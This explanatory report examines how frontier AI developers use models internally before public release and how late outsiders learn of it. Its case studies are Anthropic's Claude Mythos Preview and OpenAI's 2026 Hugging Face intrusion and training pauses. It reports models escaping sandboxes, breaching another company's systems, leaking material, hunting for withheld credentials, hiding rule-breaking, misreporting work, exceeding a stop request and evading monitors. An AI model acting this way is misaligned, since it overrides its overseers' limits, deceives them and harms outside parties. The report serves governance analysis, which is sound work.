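# Internal deployment of frontier AI models: consequential decisions with no launch date

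## What internal deployment is and why it has no public date

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for practical work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever offers it to anyone else. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff use new models to write software, run experiments, test other models and produce training data, often months before outsiders learn that the models exist. Release, or external deployment, starts when a developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company, whether a few partners or the general public.

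Most people notice only a model's release, which has a date, an announcement and usually a system card, the document in which a developer reports the model's tests, capabilities and risks. Internal deployment may have none of these and still have large effects. In late 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) includes this figure among its examples of what already happens out of public view. When a model writes the code that trains the next model, decisions about who may use that model, and with what permissions, affect people well beyond the company. Outsiders who want a say in such a decision first have to know that it is coming. They lack an external clock, a date or event visible to them from which they could learn that a decision is near and how long they have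 to respond.

### Where to draw the boundary

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same words, but add that the system must already be functioning and performing tasks. This separates internal deployment from development, when engineers are still building the system.

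In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively". They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, even if customers can also buy it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development work or operational infrastructure, such as machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the core systems.

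Under the exclusive definition, a model stops being internally deployed as soon as its developer starts selling it, even though the developer's engineers keep using it with the same permissions as before. One of Kwon and Casper's own examples raises this problem. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, a programming tool, on the company's private code, but Anthropic also sells it. Stix and colleagues count the prompts and databases around a model as part of the "system", so an in-house configuration of a public model could still be exclusive to its developer. But then whether a system counts as internally deployed depends on configuration details that no outsider can see.

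The privileged-task definition misses work that has little to do with building AI. Kwon and Casper worry, for instance, about a company that turns a highly capable model on detailed records of its users' behaviour in order to keep them engaged for longer. They quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok, the model of his company xAI, to read every post on his social network and match users with content. Nothing like that appears on the list of Charnock and colleagues, who also set aside, under the separate name of "unreleased models", the danger that somebody steals a model far ahead of anything public. (They expect developers to use nearly all such models for privileged tasks anyway.)

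For a question about timing, it seems best to define internal deployment broadly, as using a model for practical work of any kind, whether or not the model is public, because the consequences come from that work. Secrecy also matters, because outsiders may not know a model exists until it is released.

### From snapshot to release

A developer trains a model over weeks or months by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and saves copies, called snapshots, along the way. Researchers can run a snapshot before training has finished and before anyone has taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Few people use it at this point and it has access to very little, but it is already worth stealing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, points out in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that stored weights are a hazard in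 themselves. Withdrawing a model from use ends the risks of that use, but its weights can be stolen for as long as they exist.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report on that document by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes each stage in detail. During research the model stays in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection. The company does not yet trust alignment, the training that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm on its own, so it relies on the sandbox and on monitoring. Few people are involved at this stage, but there may be many agents, programs in which a model acts on its own. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together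 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It is debatable whether that is still only research or already practical work.

Employees then move from the sealed environment to everyday use, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT. OpenAI uses the term "internal deployment" only for this step. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Afterwards, the company watches above all for data leaving its systems. It also applies the same filters it uses for the public to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

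Kwon and Casper, writing ten months earlier, describe looser habits across the industry. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and they give internal models permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs or writing to experimental code. Access varies as well. Stix and colleagues imagine it being given to a few executives, to selected teams, or to the whole company, including contractors. They also include other AI systems among the users, which may call on the new model with no employee involved.

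A developer may first give outside access to partners, such as evaluators, government bodies or selected customers. The model can access less when partners use it than when employees do, because partners typically use a metered and logged interface with limited permissions, and the model doesn't work on the developer's own code for them. General release brings many more users, of more kinds, and some of them will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more safety tests before general release and publishes a system card. For its most capable models it also brings in outside testers, and after release it searches across accounts for signs of misuse.

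A model can thus have access to most of the company's own systems while staff are using it, before the company has published a system card. By the time the card is published, the public version has much narrower access, but the staff version may keep all its permissions.

Internal deployment can last a long time. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so from roughly September 2022. OpenAI therefore already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT on an older model on 30 November 2022. The six-month figure covers only availability and doesn't show how much staff relied on GPT-4. Stix and colleagues found little other public evidence, but they give two more examples of models kept internal. Voice Engine, OpenAI's model for synthetic speech, remained internal for more than a year, and Meta used TestGen-LLM, a system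 that writes code for testing Instagram and Facebook, only in-house. By 2025, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were routinely kept internal for months before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

### What "no external clock" can mean

Regulators are used to products, which have versions and customers who need the version they bought to keep working. An assessor can test a product before sale, certify it and check it again later. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models lack these checkpoints. Without customers to satisfy, a company can keep training the model on internal code, connect it to new tools, let it work alongside other models and split it into variants for different teams. They describe a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, engineers retrain it daily and change its tools and workflows. By March its capabilities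 may be quite different, although each change looked too small to report. Reliance can also grow gradually, as staff move from trying the model to depending on it with "no single triggering moment".

Charnock and colleagues accept this argument and conclude that there is probably no natural time to report on an internal model. They propose a report whenever the model's use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

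Kwon and Casper argue that a model can drift into daily use, but they do not document a particular case. Evidence published since then suggests that staff access, at least, often begins at a definite moment. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post, Brinton points to a METR chart that plots Anthropic's internal snapshots by "the date most Anthropic employees could use them", so someone must have switched that access on. OpenAI likewise requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide internal use. Three things still change gradually after that: how much unsupervised work people hand over, which systems the model may alter, and whether the company could still manage without it.

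So "no external clock" can describe quite different situations. In one, reliance on the model grew in small steps, so nobody made a decision on a particular date. Asking the company to disclose the date would then achieve nothing, but a fixed reporting calendar or a threshold might help. Kwon and Casper mention a cap on the total computing power a model uses while it works, which companies would find hard to game but which may be a poor measure of risk.

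In other cases the decision has a date, but the company keeps it private. This seems true of the dates when Anthropic gave its staff access to models, since METR could chart them afterwards. In such cases, a short public notice at the time would have been enough for outsiders to start counting from that date.

The date may also be known but have no rule attached, so nothing obliges the company to wait, consult or answer. Two proposals from late 2026 address this. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but wants the model to spend at least 90 days in public use first. The public-use requirement matters more to outsiders than the length of the wait, because they can see a release, but a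 company could begin and end a waiting period without telling anyone. Rules can also exist without a public date, as in California and New York, which require large developers to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter.

### The case for concern, and how much of this is ordinary research

METR's essay argues that testing a model just before release is not enough. Such tests suit toys and cars, where the main danger is to the customer. But before a powerful model has any customers, an employee might misuse it in secret, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strict security long before there is any product.

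Stix and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a company uses its best model to speed up AI research, then uses the resulting better model for the next round, with people checking a smaller share of the work each time. They fear two outcomes in particular. A scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use its role in the research to gather computing power and to influence its successors. The loop could also work as the company hoped and give a small group of people enormous economic and political power before anyone outside the company noticed.

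In April 2025 the evidence for this was thin. Stix and colleagues called their own comparison of internal and external systems speculative, and the scheming that researchers had observed was clumsy and took place in controlled tests. By late 2026 the concern had reached official bodies. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. Some of the people closest to the models are also worried, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. Their fears are no substitute for measurements, but outsiders have few measurements to go on. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) concludes that legal safeguards must cover risky internal uses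 as well as public releases.

Much internal use is ordinary research. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, and even *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a commentary on the dangers of secret models, welcomes the months of internal testing. Those months could also give defenders time to fix software vulnerabilities before attackers get similar tools. Staff use is also a useful test, and OpenAI considers what it learns from it when making release decisions. Kwon and Casper concede that the line between using a model and studying it is hard to draw, since a model that speeds up research is both a working tool and an object of study. A rule that covered every experiment would burden legitimate research. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and METR accepts that openness sometimes reduces security.

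This reply is strong for experiments inside a sealed environment, where a public review of every run would be absurd, but much weaker once the model leaves that environment. OpenAI holds a safety review at that point, so at least one company can tell the two situations apart. Kwon and Casper suggest that the law could also draw the line by function, based on whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. But regulators would mostly have to rely on the company's own answers.

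### What has changed since April 2025

Stix and colleagues wrote that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", which was slightly overstated even then. That month's version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" capability level, regardless of plans for release. But this was OpenAI's own policy, which it could rewrite.

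The law now partly covers internal deployment. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with a code of practice that covers a model's whole lifecycle. California's law followed in September and New York's in December, and both explicitly address internal use.

Outside evaluators have also begun to examine internal models. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk report that appeared in May 2026. By September, the heads of frontier companies had committed to embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that these assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least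 every quarter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four assessors.

A fair amount of governance therefore exists now. Most of it provides information to regulators or to assessors the company has given access, and the public reads a report later. None of these measures gives the public notice before a developer gives its staff a new model.

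### What a public deliberation needs in order to start

The lack of notice is a particular problem for deliberative processes such as citizens' assemblies. In these organised discussions, members of the public or their representatives learn about a question, weigh reasons and give a judgment. METR wrote that the public has a right to understand what is going on "so they can give input or prepare". Late information is better than none for people who need to prepare, but they can give input only while someone can still change the decision.

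A deliberation needs a question, and a panel can discuss one such as "Should this developer let its new model change training code without human review?" only if it knows that the new model exists. The panel's judgment also has to go to a person or body with authority over the choice and some reason to listen. For internal deployment, that is usually the company's management, which has no general duty to receive or answer a judgment from the public. The panel's members also need information they can trust, and the company holds most of it.

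Finding participants, briefing them and letting them argue takes at least several weeks, and it must all happen before the decision is final. GPT-4's six months would probably have been enough if anyone outside had known on the first day.

A panel could avoid part of the problem by considering a general question in advance, such as what conditions every developer should meet before its staff use a new model. It would then not need to know the date of any particular decision. It would still need someone to address its answer to, and that answer might not suit a model with abilities nobody had foreseen.

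It is also not obvious when a choice becomes fixed. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its staff, which stops the risks of further use, but the work the model has already done remains, including code now running in the company's systems and training data that has already shaped a successor. A deliberation that began three months into internal use might still influence permissions, monitoring or the terms of release, but come too late to affect the next model.

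For any particular model or incident, then, one has to ask who decided what, and when. One also has to ask how outsiders found out, which choices were still open when they did, and how long the disclosure lag was, meaning the time between the start of internal use (or an incident in it) and the first public knowledge of it.

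## Claude Mythos Preview: 24 hours of review, then six weeks of internal use

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic opened to its own staff on 24 February 2026 and later decided not to offer to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, gives the date staff access began, which outsiders can usually only guess for a new model.

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be far stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. The company was worried enough about damage to its internal systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff access to a model. The review went well, and Anthropic made an early version widely available internally on 24 February.

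The public found out by accident 30 days later, on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that a draft blog post about the model was in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed the store and blamed human error in setting up its publishing software. It also confirmed that "early access customers" were testing the model. The article does not mention that staff had already been using the model for a month.

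Anthropic gave its own account on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. It released the system card and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which analyses the harm the model might do by acting on its own. The company also announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

Some outsiders had known for longer. The Glasswing announcement named eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations with access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

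| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | An early version opens to staff after a 24-hour review | 0 |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Some outside partners start using the model | Unknown |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak and Anthropic confirms that the model exists | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and announces partner access | 42 |

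The disclosure lag was therefore 30 days, and it would have been 42 if Anthropic had configured its software correctly. Both are much shorter than GPT-4's six months. But the leak came a month after Anthropic made its decision, so outsiders still had no date to plan around beforehand.

### What happened in the 24 hours

Anthropic had previously let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Early snapshots could go straight into agentic tools such as Claude Code, where a model edits files and runs commands, sometimes with little human approval. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of these tools for 24 hours and restricted it to a small group of testers. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against it from inside the company's systems.

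Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They expanded the usual automated audit, in which software puts a model through many invented situations and checks for bad behaviour. They also ran a version that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better. In another assessment, they checked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

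The team also measured how much the model could work out without writing down its reasoning, since monitors can only read written reasoning. They replayed a week of requests from Anthropic's programmers and watched what the model did. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to help with either kind of theft, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning a consistent hidden aim of the model's own. However, the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. Based on these findings, the team recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and the block was lifted.

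This decision had a date, a body of evidence and somebody in charge, but outsiders could not see it. Although Anthropic's description of the review names no individual and mentions no outside participant, it leaves little doubt that people with authority considered holding the model back and chose not to.

The expansion that followed was closer to the gradual drift that Kwon and Casper describe. As staff found the model reliable, they came to use it broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. Anthropic gives no date for these changes, and they may not have a specific one. Outsiders would have learned from a public notice on 24 February that staff had access, but not how much unsupervised work the model would be doing by mid-March.

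### What the review missed

Anthropic calls the review a coarse check on the most acute risks, and says it found the most concerning behaviours only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. It reports "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all with early versions.

In one test, an early version of the model was told to try to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites. An early version also put internal technical material on a public page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Early versions searched for credentials that Anthropic had withheld from them, and in rare cases tried to hide that they had broken a rule. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut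 down all the similar evaluations that colleagues were running.

Anthropic's monitoring software detected attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The company believes that in these cases the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic saw no comparably severe misbehaviour from the final version, though it does not think the tendency is completely gone.

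Still, Anthropic says it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally. Training had shown milder forms of this behaviour, but nobody knew how it would carry over to real work. The automated audits were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. The early versions also looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every test of a model's inclinations. The added danger came mainly from their greater ability and the harder jobs staff gave them. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may run greater risks than a novice's because the expert takes them up more dangerous mountains.

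A longer review would probably have caught some of the problems. Anthropic admits that the 24-hour limit encouraged its testers to focus on blatant failures, and it now wants to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot. But very rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts from varied work, which a small group of testers can't produce. Keeping the group small limits the danger, but it also limits what the company can learn. Extra days would help less than widening access in stages, starting where the model can do the least damage.

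There is a good case that internal use worked as it should. Staff found the faults, Anthropic changed the training at several points in response, and the version it described in April was much better behaved. If the company had gone straight to a general release, its customers would have encountered these faults first. But this also supports METR's argument about danger before release. The model was working on live systems, and some of the consequences reached the public internet before the public knew the model existed.

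Anthropic also produced the count of incidents itself. It decided which ones were significant, and its monitors can report only what they detect. In April, it acknowledged that errors it discovered late had put it at risk of overestimating how well it could monitor models through their written reasoning. Its August 2026 risk report, discussed in a blogger's long commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gave a more precise figure. The company estimated that Mythos Preview's written reasoning had accidentally influenced its reward in 5.1% of training episodes. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic believes the error did make Mythos Preview harder to monitor.

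### What was still open on 26 March

Fortune's article appeared 30 days after the decision to open the model to staff. According to Anthropic, staff were by then using the model heavily for coding and data generation, and it also contributed to research, model training, security and the safeguards on other models. Withdrawing it on 27 March would have left a month of its code and training data in place.

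The form of release was largely settled too. The leaked draft already described a cautious start with a small group of organisations, so that defenders could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Nolan reported that the file was laid out as a finished web page, with headings and a publication date. Outsiders who objected to the plan had twelve days before Anthropic announced it, too little time for a citizens' panel, and some partners were already at work.

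A panel convened after the leak could still have usefully considered what permissions the staff version should have, how much of its work people should check, and whether Anthropic should ever make such a model generally available. It could also have asked for a longer review next time. But nobody outside Anthropic had enough information to discuss the permissions or the checking properly until the April documents came out. METR's report, which covered some of the same weeks, came out only in May.

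Earlier notice would have helped only if it had come well before the 24-hour review, because an announcement at the start would have given the public one day. Anthropic had noticed the model's progress during training, early enough to design a new procedure and assemble a team. The system card does not specify how long this took.

Early notice is risky when a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, because thieves could learn what to steal and rivals could learn what to imitate. But a very brief notice, such as "A model significantly stronger than our best public one will open to staff on this date," would reveal little about how the model works. The eleven partners and the early customers learned far more than that before the public did, so Anthropic evidently thought some disclosure was compatible with security.

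### A risk report on the same day

On 24 February, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to staff. The same day, it introduced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and published the first report required by that version, the *Risk Report* (2026). Risk reports come out every three to six months whether or not a model is released, so in principle they are well suited to models that have no launch date.

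Under version 3.0, a risk report has to cover every public model. It covers an internal model only "when we determine that these models could pose significant risks" that go "above and beyond those posed by our public models". At a minimum, this includes any model the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The system card names Opus 4.6 as the most capable model in February's risk report, so Mythos Preview does not seem to have qualified that month.

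Readers on LessWrong noticed the shared date after the system card appeared, and asked whether the report should have included the new model. To some, the omission seemed inconsistent with the 24-hour review, because they thought Anthropic would have invented a new safety procedure only if it suspected that this model was riskier than the public ones.

The coincidence is weak evidence of anything deliberate. One reader pointed out that a company that wanted to keep the model out of the report could have opened it to staff a day later. The shared date only makes it unclear which came first. Such a report also takes a long time to prepare, so an early snapshot that had just finished its first tests would have been hard to add. There is no known public explanation from Anthropic.

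A better explanation for the omission is that Anthropic, as it admitted, did not know how risky the early versions were. If so, it had not determined that the model was unusually risky, and the policy did not require it to include the model. But the rule is flawed. A company has to tell the public about an internal model only once it concludes that the model is unusually risky, and Anthropic learned about the risk mostly by using the model. Such a rule is likely to produce a report after the period when the company knows least about the risk, which is when outside scrutiny might have been most useful.

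Another deadline also depends on the word "determine". Anthropic must publish a discussion of how an internal model changes its risk assessment within 30 days of determining that the model falls within the scope of its risk reports, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* calculates that the discussion would have been due by about 25 March if the company had made its determination on 24 February. It came out on 7 April, so Anthropic must have made the determination after 8 March or not at all.

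It is also debatable whether Mythos Preview ever met the test. Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model acting on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models". One can argue that any clear increase counts as a significant risk beyond that of the public models, or that a very low risk isn't significant even if it is higher than theirs. The post's author favors neither reading and thinks it unclear whether Anthropic missed this deadline.

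The author is more confident about a different charge. The policy also requires a risk discussion when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a much more capable model, and the launch partners had access weeks before 7 April. The system card cites this requirement, which suggests that Anthropic regarded the April release to a limited group as a public deployment. If so, the earlier release to an even smaller group would seem to count too. In the comments, a reader objected that "public deployment" naturally means one that the general public can use. The passage in the system card might be left over from a draft written when Anthropic expected a full release.

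The objection is reasonable, but if it is right, the policy had rules for purely internal use and for general release, and nothing specific for a model available to a few dozen large organisations. The author concedes that much of this is nitpicking. But the details matter to anyone who hopes to use such a policy as an external clock, because both deadlines depend on terms that only Anthropic can apply.

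Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, introduces a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before a report's publication. Each report now describes the company's models as they stood on that date. Anthropic says it holds these reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards and found it hard to add recent developments at short notice. The change is sensible for the reports' quality, but it makes them less current. A model that opened to staff on the day of publication would be left out if the coverage date was earlier. The separate 30-day duty still applies to riskier internal models and still runs from the company's own determination.

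If Anthropic deploys an internal model of this riskier kind between two reports, the policy requires the next report to explain how Anthropic decided to do so and whether the decision still seems reasonable. The public may therefore get an explanation of an approval like the one in February, but possibly not for several months.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic promised in the system card to repeat the review for future models, and by August some form of review was part of its process. OpenAI now has one too. thezvi reports that Anthropic's review before internal deployment is much shorter than its fuller assessments and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. He does not say how many hours it takes. Most or all of the evidence comes from older snapshots because tests on the new snapshot are not yet complete.

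The clearest example is a model that the August risk report calls only "Model 2". Before opening it widely, Anthropic deployed it in a limited way in places with better controls. This is an improvement on February, when Mythos Preview went from a small test group to widespread use after a single day. It addresses the dilemma in the Mythos Preview review, since the company can collect evidence from real work while limiting the damage from unexpected problems.

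thezvi welcomes the review but questions the order of events. If internal deployment is where the greatest danger lies, then the main assessment ought to come before it, and a brief discussion based on older snapshots seems the wrong way round. Anthropic could answer that much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist until people use the model, as its experience with Mythos Preview showed. Still, it could delay wide use until the new snapshot had gone through more of the tests. That would be expensive, and thezvi expects the expense to become harder to avoid as models improve.

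Model 2 also shows how much can now depend on risk reports. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company does not intend to release the model, although it appears to be more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model. Anthropic's risk report also raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On an internal benchmark of problems its researchers had already solved, Model 2 found the underlying cause in 62.8% of cases, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff, and a model that does well on this test can be valuable to the company even if it is never released.

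*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, points out that Model 2 was already Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July, the August report's coverage date. Axios published its article on 14 August. If that was when the public first heard of Model 2, the disclosure lag was at least 30 days, about as long as the lag that the leak ended in March. The true figure depends on when staff began using the model.

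Anthropic has since said that it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. That could make incidents public sooner, but it may not reveal when staff start using a model. The public learned that date for Mythos Preview from the system card published with its limited release, and Anthropic plans no release for Model 2.

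## OpenAI's research models in 2026: an intrusion, two pauses and new review stages

OpenAI also had a model in 2026 that it never planned to release, and the public learned of it because of an accident. In July, while OpenAI was testing its hacking ability, the model escaped a sealed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which played a smaller part in the intrusion.

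In OpenAI's current terms, this model was still at the research stage. Staff were testing it but did not yet rely on it for everyday work. The case for leaving such experiments to the company depends on the test environment remaining sealed.

### From the first warnings to the full report

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure, but OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity. The next day, staff linked the activity to the intrusion, informed Hugging Face and began to contain the problem. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, two days after the alert and ten days after the models first got into Hugging Face's systems. This was quicker than the 30 days that passed before the public heard of Mythos Preview.

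The warnings had begun much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to one of the cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on-call staff advised against stopping the test because they didn't think it necessary. After an outage on 4 July, staff opened a security incident, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The activity that led to the intrusion began the next day.

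Somebody therefore chose to let a test continue on 27 June, and somebody chose to restart testing on 7 July. Both decisions came within two weeks of the intrusion, but the people involved seem to have treated them as routine technical matters. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July response didn't grasp the significance of what the agents had been doing. A duty to announce important decisions would not have helped here, because nobody with enough authority knew there was an important decision to make.

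The first public description of the model was also misleading. On 21 July, OpenAI called it a "pre-release" model, which suggested that a launch was coming. A week later, the company explained that the model was an internal research prototype, never meant for the public, and that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check the reconstruction of events. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, investigated why the models behaved as they did and published their own report the same day. OpenAI had engaged all three, and their work gave the public an account that did not come only from OpenAI. However, OpenAI describes no role for them in deciding which work could restart.

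OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it applies to its public products, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In similar tests it later ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could be more than a hundred times lower. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

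Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed gaps in the company's controls and also said its models had improved faster than it expected. If the experts are right, the July intrusion called for better engineering, and a public debate would have added little. But engineering alone can't settle how much evidence a company should have before it resumes work after a pause, a question OpenAI had to answer twice by October.

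### The August pause

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. The company described this process on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also disclosed that its latest models intended for release had a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

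The public learned of this pause only afterwards. OpenAI gave no start date, but if the two weeks were over by 18 August, they had begun by 4 August at the latest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. But thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* had already praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment while it built new safeguards, and for reporting this in detail. Both accounts can be true if a pause in staff use doesn't count as a pause in development.

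The August pause is hard to attribute to a single trigger. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the intrusion and because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, when the pause had probably already begun. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders who had read the framework closely could have expected some sort of pause, but they could not have predicted the form or timing of this one.

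OpenAI's statement doesn't name the person or body that ordered the pause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI had been briefing that committee regularly on its emergency controls since July. The leadership probably ordered the pause with the committee's knowledge. There is no sign that anyone outside the company had a say in the pause or the resumption. OpenAI wrote that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

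The company was much faster with its news about Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which disclosed what it had concluded the previous night. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) added that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. So a developer can disclose a major fact about an unreleased model within a day, even when the model's hacking ability makes it attractive to thieves. However, the notice covered what Astra could do, but not how many employees were using it or for what.

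Two larger decisions were still open on 18 August, and the public knew about both. OpenAI's biggest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until the company had more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked, and it remained on hold on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

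These two decisions were better subjects for a public panel than anything in July. Its members could have discussed what evidence should be enough to start the big run, or who should check that evidence, without having to understand the details of the intrusion. The new framework was an even better subject because it would apply to later models that nobody outside OpenAI had heard of yet. But OpenAI announced no date for either decision, so a panel that began work in August could not have known whether it had a week or six months. OpenAI also announced no procedure for comments and had not promised to consider the panel's answer.

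### Rules for disclosing incidents

On 4 September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed another undisclosed episode at OpenAI. They had found roughly 17,000 posts by the company's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

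The company published that framework on 16 September. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams review it. They then put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time allowed before publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer than 12 business days |

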